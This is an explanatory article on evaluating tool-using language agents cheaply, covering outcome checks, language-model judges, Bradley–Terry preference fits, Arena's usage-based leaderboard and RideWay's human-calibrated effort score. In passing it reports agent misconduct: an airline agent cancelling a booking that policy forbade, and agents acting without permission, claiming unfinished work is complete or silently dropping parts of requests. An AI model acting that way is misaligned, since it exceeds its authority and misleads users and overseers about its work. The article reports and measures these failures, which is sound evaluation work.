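# Evaluating tool-using language agents cheaply, with automatic judges calibrated to human preferences

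## Agents, human judgements and automatic judges

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a command shell or a booking system. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and operate office programs, and anyone who builds or buys an agent needs to know how well it works. Human judgement is the standard for this, but it is slow and expensive to collect. Evaluators therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to build, test and correct automatic scores, which cost little and can cover every run. The methods come partly from the statistics of paired comparisons, which long predates language models, and partly from the recent practice of having one language model grade another.

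### One booking, three measurements

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment for agents that book rides. The agent can call 26 tools, of which 18 only read information (look up a saved address, estimate a trip, match drivers) and 8 change something (create an order, cancel it, update the destination). Another language model plays the customer.

In one task, a customer wants a ride with a male driver who does not smoke. The agent typically looks up the address, asks for an estimate, searches for a suitable driver and creates an order, reading the result of each call before making the next. The customer then changes the time of the ride, and the agent has to alter the booking without losing the driver preference. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with its messages, tool calls, tool results and final output. It is separate from the final state of the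 database, which contains the orders the agent left there, and does not always show all of that state.

An evaluator may want to know whether the run succeeded, which of two runs a person would prefer, or how much effort the run cost the user. These can come apart, and on this task they did. Han and colleagues had two runs that their automatic graders had both passed. One used five tool calls and the other ten, so a simple count favours the shorter run. The human annotator preferred the longer one. Its extra calls had matched a driver again and restored the customer's preference on both bookings, while the shorter run had dropped it. (One may well ask whether the shorter run should have passed at all.)

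Some tasks take more steps than others, so effort has to be measured against a baseline. Han and colleagues had people do each task in the agent's place, with the same simulated customer. They used the median number of tool calls and messages as the reference and counted anything above it as excess. In one successful run on an airport pickup task, the agent sent 18 messages where the reference was 11. It asked for the same address three times, although the customer had twice told it to handle the matter. Of the 496 successful trajectories in the study's comparisons, only about a third had no excess messages, and even fewer had no excess tool calls.

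### Where a verdict comes from

Once the preparation is done, the cheapest verdict to obtain is an outcome check, a program that compares the final state of the environment with what the task required. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) describe the usual construction in *A Matter of TASTE*. The task's author writes a correct sequence of tool calls, which determines a target state. A run passes if it ends in an equivalent state, by any route. These checks can be very exact. In one retail task from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of one particular item, with one particular credit card as the payment method, and its messages to the customer contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

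Running such a check takes almost no resources. Most of the work is in writing the task, since the author has to compose the instructions, set up the environment, work out the correct calls and make sure that an agent can reach the target state. The check ignores how the agent gets there. Keren and colleagues note that a single pass or fail on the end state ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

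Outcome checks are also wrong more often than their precision suggests. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were mistaken. In 10.7% of the runs, the check had rejected a valid solution, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. One desktop task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. Because the sample contained only recorded failures, it does not show how often checks pass failed runs. *Veritas* (2026) gives some evidence of that error. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted output. In Agents' Last Exam, the checks for 27 of 82 tasks either accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. These are counts of tasks with a confirmed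 defect, so they do not translate directly into a share of wrong verdicts.

Outside a benchmark, there is usually no target state to compare an agent's result with. A company whose agent talks to real customers doesn't know in advance what the database should contain after each conversation, so people or automatic judges have to evaluate the agent.

A human label is any human judgement used as the reference. It can be a pass or fail verdict, a rating, or a preference vote, in which a person chooses between two outputs or trajectories for the same task. People can notice things that nobody thought to write a program to check for, but they need time. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer service and 30 for data-science code, even though its annotators only had to review errors that a language model had already flagged. It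 also cites around two hours per trajectory for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

People also disagree, more on some questions than on others. Han and colleagues had a second annotator relabel 23 pairs of runs that differed only in their tool calls, and the two annotators agreed on 78.3% of them. They agreed on all 17 pairs that differed in the amount of conversation. Most pairs in the study have only one vote, so such disagreements would normally go unnoticed.

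A judge is an automatic evaluator, usually a language model, that reads an agent's work and gives a verdict or a score. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the simplest case as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the work under evaluation, C is the material that the evaluator supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. C often includes a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading, and sometimes a reference answer. The attraction is scale, since the same instructions serve for any number of runs and each verdict takes only another call to the model. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a judge grade 2,160 customer-service conversations.

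The formula also shows the judge's main weakness, which is that its verdict cannot take into account anything outside x and C. If the decisive fact is in a database that the judge never sees, the judge has to go by how the conversation reads. A judge can also go wrong when it has the evidence. In one of Im's cases, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The outcome check failed the run because the final database differed from the correct one, but the conversation had ended politely and the judge passed it. This is a false pass, a failed run that the judge counts as a success. Judges also have systematic biases, for example towards longer answers.

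Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and ran an early systematic test of it. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons without ties, while the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors voted between the answers of two anonymous models, provided human preferences on a larger scale, with about 240,000 votes by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Both papers studied chat answers, which are far shorter than most agent trajectories and don't alter a database.

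A reward model is a cheaper and narrower kind of judge. Its developers train it on human comparisons to give each output a single score, which is higher for outputs that people tend to prefer. Arena, which runs public leaderboards of AI models, trains one on millions of votes and uses its scores in place of human votes on new models until enough people have voted. A reward model costs little to run, but someone must first collect the votes, which go out of date as models improve and users expect more. The score comes without an explanation. Success on chat answers also may not carry over to agents. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on pairs of whole trajectories, and both were much less accurate when the trajectories were long.

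### From votes to strengths

A preference vote concerns two competitors, while an evaluator usually wants a score for each of them. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength β and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(a beats b) = σ(β_a − β_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

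The function σ turns any number into a probability. If agent a has strength 1.0 and agent b has strength 0.5, the difference is 0.5, and σ(0.5) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 1 / 1.607 ≈ 0.62. So a should win about 62% of its comparisons with b. Two agents of equal strength should each win half.

Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so analysts commonly fix one competitor's strength at zero. If a third agent, c, is fixed at zero, the model predicts that b beats c 62% of the time and that a beats c 73% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared a with c. This lets the model work with fewer votes. But it assumes that a single strength describes each agent, so it cannot represent a cycle in which a tends to beat b, b tends to beat c, and c tends to beat a.

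A program fits the strengths by finding the values that make the observed votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the result that occurred, and the program adjusts all the strengths to minimize the total penalty. In the example, a win for a adds 0.47 and a win for b adds 0.97. Ties need an extra rule; Han and colleagues count each tie as half a win for each side.

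The competitors can also be single trajectories instead of agents, and their strengths can come from a formula instead of being free numbers. For example, a reward model computes a score from the text of each answer, and that score serves as β. Arena converts the difference between two reward scores into a probability with the softmax function, which for two outputs is exactly σ.

### Agreement and calibration

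Three measures describe how closely a judge follows people, or one person follows another.

- Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict.
- Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is what the two raters would reach if each kept their own rate of passes but handed them out at random.
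- Kendall's tau compares two orderings: the share of pairs that both put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It runs from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed), and a variant called tau-b allows for ties.

Kappa matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 90% of runs succeed, a judge that passes every run has 90% raw agreement with people but a kappa of zero. The automatic graders in *RideWay* had a much higher kappa of 0.813, based on 75 runs that a person relabelled without seeing the automatic verdicts. Raw agreement was 90.7%, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%. The study's effort score put 78.7% of unseen pairs in the order that the annotators chose and 21.3% in the opposite order. This accuracy is equivalent to a tau-b of 0.573, the difference between the two shares.

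Calibration has two meanings in this literature. It can mean fitting an automatic score to human judgements, for instance by setting the weight of an extra message so that the score ranks runs as people do. In statistics, it more often means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the runs that a judge gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. A judge can have either property without the other. If 70% of runs succeed and the judge gives every run a 70% chance, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish good runs from bad ones. Below, calibration on its own means fitting to human judgements.

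### Few labels and many scores

People would need about 330 hours to review 1,000 customer-service trajectories at 20 minutes each, while an automatic judge could grade them all without taking up anyone's time. If the budget covers only 100 human labels, the estimated success rate of an agent that truly succeeds on 70% of its tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, even if every label is correct. That margin is too wide to distinguish the agent from one that succeeds on 75%.

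An automatic judge could grade 10,000 runs instead, which would shrink the margin of error to under one point. But if it passes every good run and also one failed run in five, the estimate settles at 76%, which is too high, and grading more runs won't correct it. An evaluator therefore has to combine a few noisy human labels with many biased automatic scores to get a trustworthy estimate.

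## How people's preferences about agents are collected

Evaluators collect human preferences about agents in two main ways. In a blind paired vote, a person gives the same task to two anonymous agents and picks the better attempt. Evaluators can also let people use a single agent for their own work and record how they react. Votes are easier to interpret, but ordinary use produces far more data.

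### The blind paired vote

Chatbot Arena popularized paired votes for chat answers. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied them to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

1. The user picks Windows or Ubuntu and sets up a desktop. There are more than 600 prepared starting states, and users can also upload files, open websites or copy a code repository.
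2. The user writes a task in plain language, such as sending the CV on the desktop to a jobs channel in Slack.
3. The platform draws two agents at random and gives each one a virtual machine, without showing their names.
4. Both agents work at the same time. If one of them has a question, it appears in a message box for the user to answer.
5. The user watches the two recordings side by side and chooses A, B or a tie, with a separate option for "both bad". The user also marks each run as correct, partially correct or wrong.
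6. The platform reveals which agents they were.

The two agents' machines have to match, or the vote may reflect a difference between the desktops. Both machines start from the same disk image, with the same software versions and setup script, and the platform logs identifiers for all of these. Both agents have the same screen resolution and 50-step limit. They run in parallel because live websites change.

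The side of the screen on which an agent's work appears can affect votes too. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported in May 2026 that voters in one of its chat formats favoured the model on the left, and Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry fit to account for this. *LH-Bench* (2026), which had people compare user interfaces built by agents, randomized left and right for every vote. Randomizing keeps such a bias from helping any particular agent, but the bias still makes the votes noisier.

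Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201, covering 12 agents, after removing duplicate tasks, questions that didn't need a computer, and sessions with technical faults. To check consistency, they had three people independently label 100 trajectories. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness. The ranking of agents stayed similar when they altered 10% of the votes at random, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 between the new and original orders, but tau fell to 0.61 when they altered 30%.

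Small gaps on the leaderboard deserve more caution. Wang and colleagues convert model strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 1,140, a lead that implies a win rate of only about 54%. Wang and colleagues report that the two models' confidence intervals do not overlap. This is hard to reconcile with their power analysis, which gives about a 90% chance of detecting a 50-point gap, nearly twice the gap between these models. It seems safer to treat the two as tied.

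### Why the order differed from benchmarks

These agents date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them, but the reversals are still informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 and OpenAI's Operator in the votes. On WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks of web browsing, both of those agents ranked above it. CoAct-1, which can run code as well as click, had reported a leading score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of scripted desktop tasks. It came fifth in the votes, and users marked 41.8% of its runs correct. (It had only 110 votes, so its exact place is uncertain.)

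Part of the explanation is that users set different tasks from OSWorld's. Their instructions averaged about 17 words, often left out details such as a file's location, and in many cases had no single right answer. Wang and colleagues sorted 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's and ranked the agents separately on each group. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first in both groups, while UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. It could also mean that UI-TARS-1.5 is better at that kind of task, but in either case OSWorld is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

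Correctness was the strongest predictor of which run won, but people judged more than the end state. When both runs were correct, users did not consistently prefer the one with fewer steps or less delay. In a close reading of 100 selected cases, Wang and colleagues found that users sometimes preferred an agent that failed but had understood the request, made progress or tried to correct itself. The link between correctness and winning is probably somewhat inflated, because the same person voted and marked the runs for correctness, and may have been readier to mark a run correct if they liked it.

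Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This is a correlation, and the number of questions partly reflects which agent was running, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were among the agents that asked useful questions.

CoAct-1's results have a more specific explanation. It often used code for tasks that needed ordinary clicks, and when the code failed, the error didn't appear in the screen recording, so the user couldn't see why the agent had failed.

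### Reading reactions from ordinary use

Arena launched Agent Arena in June 2026 and designed it to work without votes. A user brings work to the site, such as a program to debug or a document to write. The system randomly assigns an orchestrator, the main language model that decides which tools to call. The user works with that one agent in a single conversation, sometimes for hundreds of turns, and never learns which model it was. In one week around the launch, Arena counted 128,244 sessions containing 160,480 tasks, and about three quarters of the sessions used at least one tool.

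From the record of each session, Arena extracted five signals.

| Signal at launch | What counted in the agent's favour | Where the evidence came from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on the task was "approve", not "disapprove" | People |
| Praise vs. complaint | The user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaint | People |
| Steerability | After the user corrected the agent, the user accepted the fix | People |
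| Bash recovery | After an error of its own in the command shell, the agent needed few further calls to get a working command; giving up carried an extra penalty | Environment |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that did not exist | Environment |

Only the first of these is a deliberate verdict from the user. Praise, complaints and corrections are ordinary messages, and at this scale a program has to interpret them. "Make it blue instead" might be a correction or just a new idea.

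### The treatment effect

Agent Arena is a randomized trial in which the model is the treatment. It assigns models at random, so each one gets the same mix of users and tasks on average. If users picked their own model, they might save their hardest work for the strongest one, which would lower its success rate.

Let Y be the outcome of a session on one signal and T the assigned model. Arena defines the treatment effect of model t as the expected change in Y from using t in place of a model drawn from a baseline distribution, which normally gives every model an equal share. Because the assignment is random, this equals a difference between two averages:

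τ(t) = E[Y | T = t] − E[Y]

The actual shares may be unequal, for instance if a new model gets extra sessions. Arena corrects for this by giving session i the weight

w_i = q(T_i) / p_i(T_i)

where q is the model's share in the baseline and p_i is the probability with which the system really assigned it at that time. The estimate is

τ̂(t) = (Σ w_i Y_i over sessions with model t) / (Σ w_i over sessions with model t) − (Σ w_i Y_i over all sessions) / (Σ w_i over all sessions)

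Statisticians call this a self-normalized inverse-probability estimator. The weight rises as the assignment probability falls, and each average divides by its own total weight.

Suppose the system assigns model A to 80% of sessions and model B to 20%. In ten sessions, A succeeds in 6 of 8 and B in 1 of 2, so their success rates are 75% and 50%. With equal baseline shares, each A session gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each B session 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average over all sessions is

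(6 × 0.625 + 1 × 2.5) / (8 × 0.625 + 2 × 2.5) = 6.25 / 10 = 62.5%

A's effect is then 75 − 62.5 = +12.5 percentage points, and B's is −12.5. The plain average of the ten sessions is 70%, which would have put A at +5 and B at −20 only because A ran more often. Self-normalization matters when the counts differ from the planned shares. If B had run in three of the ten sessions, the weights would have added up to 11.875, and dividing by ten instead of by their sum would have inflated the average.

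Several components of an agent can vary at random, such as its model, system prompt and tools. The weight is then the product of one ratio for each component, and the same sessions can be used to estimate the effect of each choice. At launch, only the orchestrator varied. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, computes each signal separately and averages the results into a headline score called net improvement. GPT 5.5 (High) led the first leaderboard at +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 was last at −25.1%.

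Even with random assignment, a signal that exists only in some sessions can be biased. Arena's steerability signal originally covered only the moments after a correction, so a model that made many mistakes had many chances to score, while one that was right the first time got no credit. The few corrections a strong model did receive may also have come on harder tasks, in which case the models were compared on tasks of different difficulty. On September 30, 2026, Arena changed the signal to cover every turn it can judge.

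Bash recovery had the same flaw because it ignored sessions without an error. On October 12, Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per call. The old rules for detecting failures had counted correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed some real errors in chained commands. Arena replaced them with a language-model judge that decides whether a call failed through the agent's own mistake, so even this signal from the environment now depends on an automatic judge.

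If a response is likely to fail and break the session, the system may switch to another model partway through. This helps the user, but the outcome is then partly due to a model that wasn't selected in the original draw.

### The index since November 18, 2026

Arena revised the leaderboard again on November 18, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* reproduce the announcement. The headline ranking is now the Agent Arena Index, which draws on more than 10.9 million sessions. It is the equally weighted average of four signals:

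- Task Completion, the new name for confirmed success, with the same measurement;
- Praise vs. Complaint;
- Steerability, as redefined in September;
- Bash Reliability, as redefined in October.

Arena retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. It also added six narrower indexes (Agentic Work, Coding, Chat, Task Outcomes, Tool Use and Steering) and an option to view the raw signal scores.

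Arena also now anchors scores to a set of established models across releases, instead of the average of all models. Suppose that a model C joins the example above and succeeds in 90% of its sessions. The average over the three models is 71.7%, so under the old baseline A's effect would drop from +12.5 to +3.3 points, although A performs as before. With A and B as the anchors, it would stay at +12.5.

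### What each judgement costs and what it tells

A paired vote requires two agent runs and a person's time. In *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of human judgements on videos of agents playing Minecraft, 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. At the £6 an hour that Wang and colleagues paid, this would be roughly 54 pence per vote, though their raters also had to write a task and wait for the agents. The runs can cost much more than the rater. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists median costs from $0.01 per task for GPT-6 Luna (Low) to $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5 (Max).

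A reaction from ordinary use needs only one run and no payment to a rater, but it usually carries less information. Both agents in a paired vote face the same task, so its difficulty affects them equally. In Agent Arena, one model may get an easy task and another a hard one, and the difference averages out only over many sessions. If two models each succeed about half the time, measuring the gap between them to within five percentage points takes around 770 sessions per model, counting only those with a verdict. Most evaluators, unlike Arena, don't have enough traffic for this.

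The raters also differ. Wang and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and screened them for experience with chatbots. They cast 1,645 of the original votes, but only 682 passed the filters, or about two in five, compared with about six in seven of the votes from unpaid visitors. People who have to invent a task to get paid may well invent poor ones. However, the unpaid votes came from only 237 public users, by the study's count, which would mean an average of more than six remaining votes each. Agent Arena's users are also volunteers, but most bring work they want done, and they know what they meant by a request, which an outside rater has to guess.

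People who know what they want may still be unable to check whether they got it. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check chat answers, the students agreed with the original voters in 72% to 83% of comparisons. An agent's work is harder to check, and how well raters can check it depends heavily on what they can see. Computer Agent Arena shows screens but not every tool error. *DSArena* (2026) collects blind votes on data analyses, letting users compare two complete analyses and optionally give reasons for their choice. An Agent Arena user can open the files and test them over several days, but has no second attempt to compare them with. Raters can also miss defects. When requests had several explicit parts, Arena found that agents dropped one without saying so 8% of the time.

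In a paired vote, a user who sees no difference can declare a tie, and about a third of the votes in Computer Agent Arena were ties. The ranking counts both "both bad" and an ordinary tie as half a win for each side, so it doesn't reflect that both agents failed. In ordinary use, silence is hard to interpret, because a person who leaves without clicking anything may have been satisfied, given up or missed a mistake. If users of weak models tend to leave without clicking, a success rate based on clicks will overstate how often those models succeed, and random assignment will not remove the error.

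For the same reason, Arena changed its Alignment Index, which tracks agents that act without permission, claim unfinished work is complete, or attribute to users things they never said. The index used to rely on users objecting. Since November 17, language-model judges from several laboratories have read every sampled session in full, and a majority must agree before a session counts as a failure. Measured failure rates generally rose. Arena introduced stricter definitions at the same time, which explains some of the rise, but users also cannot object to unauthorized actions they don't know about. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same.

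### Whether an average is a value judgement

One objection to the Agent Arena Index is that averaging praise and shell errors requires deciding how much each should count. The objection has merit, because the choice of signals changes these weights. At launch, three of the five signals came from people, so their reactions made up 60% of the score. Arena later retired one of the other two signals because it had stopped distinguishing leading models. This raised the share of people's reactions to 75% and reduced the weight of evidence from the environment.

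Such weights can decide a ranking. Suppose that model X has effects of +8, +6 and +4 on the three human signals and −6 on Bash Reliability, while model Y has +2, +1, 0 and +6. Equal weights put X ahead, by 3.0 to 2.25. If Bash Reliability counted for half and the three human signals shared the other half equally, Y would win by 3.5 to 0. Even with equal weights, a signal on which models differ widely affects the gaps between their averages more than one on which they score similarly.

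The Agent Arena Index and the reliability score in Princeton HAL's *Methodology* both exclude safety. HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and reports safety separately because it considers safety a different kind of quality. An agent can therefore top the Agent Arena Index while doing things its users never authorized, and readers have to check the Alignment Index to find out.

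Paired votes have the same problem. A voter who prefers an agent that failed carefully to one that succeeded carelessly has weighed one quality against another without stating the weights, which may differ from voter to voter. Arena's weights are public, and it scores each signal separately, so a company that cares mostly about command-line work can apply its own. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat the index as a neutral measure of quality, but it is weaker when applied to the individual effects. It does not apply when one model beats another on all four signals, because any positive weights would then give the same order.

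## Fitting an effort score to human preferences

Arena weights its four signals equally, but evaluators can instead fit the weights to people's judgements. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed this for spoken dialogue systems, such as a voice service for train times. Users rate their satisfaction with a sample of conversations. A regression then finds the weights with which task success and various drawbacks, such as the number of utterances needed to repair misunderstandings, best predict the ratings. The evaluator can then score new conversations without asking users for more ratings.

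RideWay, the ride-booking environment, is a recent and complete example for tool-using agents. Han and colleagues fitted two weights to 320 preference votes instead of using satisfaction ratings. The resulting formula can score any number of runs on the same tasks without further human work.

### Success and reference effort

Han and colleagues put together 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese and had 24 models attempt each one three times, for a total of 4,176 runs. GPT-4.1 played the customer in every run. They fitted the weights on 44 of the tasks and kept the other 14 for testing. The test tasks need longer conversations and contain more small talk, so the test also shows whether the weights still work on a different kind of task.

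A run's effort counts only if the run succeeds, which a panel of three language models decides. Each judge grades the run three times against the task's rubric and the final state of the system, and its majority verdict stands. The run passes if at least two judges pass it. Repeating the grading helps because a judge's three verdicts differed on 2–3% of runs, even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. None of the judges was among the 24 tested models, which limits the risk of a model grading its own runs too generously.

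The reference effort for each task is the median effort of the people who did it in the agent's place. It ranged from 3 to 22 tool calls and from 3 to 23 turns, where a turn is one message from the agent to the customer. People's counts for the same task usually differed by about two, though one task took them 16, 19 and 24 calls. The exact reference seems not to matter much. When Han and colleagues raised or lowered every reference by one or two units and refitted the weights, accuracy on the test votes stayed between 78.7% and 81.3%.

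An agent that needs fewer calls than the human helpers has an excess of zero and gets no bonus.

This design adapts Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended as the field's main score. A failed run scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that reaches its goal in 20 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.5. Booking a ride has no shortest path that a program could compute, so Han and colleagues needed the human helpers. The task also involves two kinds of effort, so the score has to set how much one counts relative to the other.

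### The formula and the votes

The score of a run is

U = success × λ_tool^(excess calls) × λ_turn^(excess turns)

where success is 1 or 0 and each λ is a number between 0 and 1. A successful run with no excess scores 1, and every extra call or turn multiplies the score by its λ. Behind this is a linear cost,

C = a × (excess calls) + b × (excess turns)

with λ_tool = e^(−a) and λ_turn = e^(−b), so that a successful run scores U = e^(−C). The linear form allows a Bradley–Terry fit. The strength of a run is simply −C, and the chance that people prefer run i to run j is

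P(i preferred to j) = σ(C_j − C_i)

If j costs more than i, the difference is positive and the chance is above one half.

Every vote compared two successful runs of the same task, so annotators never had to weigh a success against a failure or a hard task against an easy one. They read both transcripts without seeing the models' names or any counts, and chose the more efficient run or declared a tie. Han and colleagues told them to look only for avoidable detours and to ignore tone, politeness and style. The researchers also included pairs in which one run had more tool calls and the other more turns, since only such pairs show how people weigh tool calls against turns.

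The fit gave a = 0.1235 and b = 0.2448, or λ_tool = 0.8838 and λ_turn = 0.7829. Each extra call lowers the score by about 12%, and each extra turn lowers it by about 22%. Han and colleagues report a penalty ratio b/a of 2.01 (the rounded values of a and b give 1.98), with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96. They computed the interval with a bootstrap, repeating the fit on 2,500 new samples drawn from the existing votes.

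Suppose that one successful run has two extra calls and one extra turn, while another has three extra turns and no extra calls.

- The first run costs 2 × 0.1235 + 0.2448 = 0.492 and scores e^(−0.492) ≈ 0.61.
- The second costs 3 × 0.2448 = 0.734 and scores e^(−0.734) ≈ 0.48.

The chance that an annotator prefers the first run is σ(0.734 − 0.492) = σ(0.242) ≈ 0.56. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the second run 44% of the time, even though the scores look well apart.

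The interval on the ratio is wide enough to change some rankings. A run with two extra calls and a run with one extra turn tie at 0.78 under the fitted weights. With a ratio of 1.40, the run with the extra turn would rank higher, and with a ratio of 2.96 it would rank lower. The whole interval lies above 1, so the votes still support weighting an extra turn more heavily than an extra call.

### What the fitting bought

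Han and colleagues tested the formula on 80 votes from the 14 unseen tasks. Five were ties, and the formula put the preferred run first in 59 of the other 75, or 78.7%. They also tried simpler rules that need no fitting. One adds up excess calls and excess turns with equal weights. Another looks at turns first and uses calls only to break ties, and a third does the reverse. The published percentages imply these counts:

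| Rule | Correct where turns differ (53 pairs) | Correct where only calls differ (22 pairs) | All 75 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 48 | 11 | 78.7% |
| Equal weights | 47 | 11 | 77.3% |
| Turns first | 49 | 11 | 80.0% |
| Calls first | 21 | 11 | 42.7% |

The fitted weights beat equal weights by one pair and lose to the turns-first rule by one pair. The fitted formula and the turns-first rule are statistically indistinguishable.

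The weights make so little difference because their precise ratio matters mainly in close trade-offs, and the test set has few of them. When two runs differ only in tool calls, any rule with a positive penalty for calls ranks the run with fewer calls higher. When one run has many more turns, almost any rule that gives turns substantial weight ranks it lower. The fitted formula was right on all 41 test pairs with a gap of more than three turns, and on 7 of the 12 with a gap of one to three. Its overall accuracy also depends on how many pairs of each kind the researchers happened to draw, so there is no reason to expect 78.7% on other test sets.

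The fitting therefore helped very little with picking the better of two runs. It did provide evidence against treating tool calls as the main part of effort, which an engineer reading server logs might well have done. It also put the penalties on a numerical scale, so an evaluator can average scores over tasks, whereas a turns-first rule can only rank runs.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) instead set the weights by hand before collecting any human judgements, and used the judgements only as a test. Their effort score applies to the questions an agent asks its user. Each question adds one point, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. A language-model judge determines both additions. Annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, so counting questions could not have predicted which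 was more tiring. They found the conversation with the higher effort score more tiring in 75% of answers that weren't ties.

Their other result raises a doubt about counting turns. When the number of questions differed, annotators said the longer list was more of a burden in 90.8% of answers, but they found that conversation more tiring overall in only 62.5%. Han and colleagues' 90.6% on pairs with different numbers of turns may likewise be partly due to the instructions, which directed annotators to the kind of waste the formula counts. That figure is good evidence about avoidable detours but weaker evidence about which run a customer would have preferred.

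### Tool calls that only look wasteful

On the 22 test pairs that differed only in tool calls, the annotator chose the run with fewer calls 11 times, so the formula, which always picks that run, was right half the time. These pairs are too few to show that people are indifferent to extra calls. The fitted penalty implies that a run with five fewer calls should win about 65% of the time, and the observed 50% is not far below that.

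Han and colleagues read the 11 cases in which the annotator preferred the run with more calls. In every case, the extra calls were mainly checks or steps to preserve something the customer had asked for. In one task, two agents planned a sightseeing tour with several stops, one in 20 calls and the other in 28. The second agent used 18 of its calls to check travel times between stops before it chose a route. The annotator preferred this longer run, although the formula ranked the shorter one higher.

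A second annotator's votes suggest that people were responding to a real difference within such pairs. The two annotators agreed on 78.3% of them (kappa 0.658), whereas the formula agreed with one annotator on 52.2% and with the other on 60.9%. Human disagreement limits how well any score can do on these pairs, but the formula falls well short of that limit. New weights could not close the gap, because a useful check and a pointless repeat add the same amount to the count.

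*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) addresses this by labelling each call as effective, redundant, a repeat or an error. For each of 191 tasks, people first work out which facts, intermediate results and final states a solution might need, and write a check for each. A call is effective if it is the first to satisfy one of these checks, or if a later effective call builds on its result. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both solved a task, but 2 of Sol's 3 steps brought new evidence, compared with 2 of DeepSeek's 15.

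This method seems closer to what the annotators cared about, but it costs much more to set up. The collection has 11,846 such facts and states, and building and running the benchmark cost about $12,000. The method can also be too strict, because an agent earns no new credit for obtaining the same fact by another route, even if it did so to check the fact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may leave out useful exploration. They also don't use preference votes to decide how heavily to penalize a redundant call.

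### How much a success is worth

Because failures score zero, the average of U combines an agent's success rate with its efficiency. The votes don't show how to weigh one against the other, because annotators only compared pairs of successes. An agent that always succeeds but takes three extra turns every time would average 0.48, ranking below one that fails half its tasks and does the rest at reference effort, which would average 0.50. Most customers would surely choose the agent that always succeeds.

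The size of the penalties depends on how consistently the annotators picked the run with less excess. If they had made the same trade-offs with fewer inconsistent votes, a and b would both have been larger. A successful run would have lost more of its credit for an extra turn, even though the annotators' opinion of extra turns was the same.

Walker and colleagues avoided this problem by including failed conversations in the regression, so users' ratings also determined the weight of success. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* (1999) applied the method to real conversations with a system named TOOT. On a common scale, task success had a weight of 0.33 and elapsed time had a weight of −0.14. A typical difference in success therefore affected satisfaction more than twice as much as a typical difference in time. Something similar would be possible for RideWay if some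 of the pairs compared an efficient failure with a laborious success.

In practice, the RideWay ranking mostly reflects success. On the 14 test tasks, the correlation between the models' success rates and their average scores is 0.959. Han and colleagues' most striking exception is MiMo v2.5 Pro, which has the highest success rate of the 24 models (87.4%) but ranks tenth on the effort score. Most of that drop is due to the change of tasks, not to wasted effort. The success rate covers all 58 tasks, while the effort score covers only the 14 test tasks. On those 14, MiMo succeeded 78.6% of the time, tying with three other models for seventh place.

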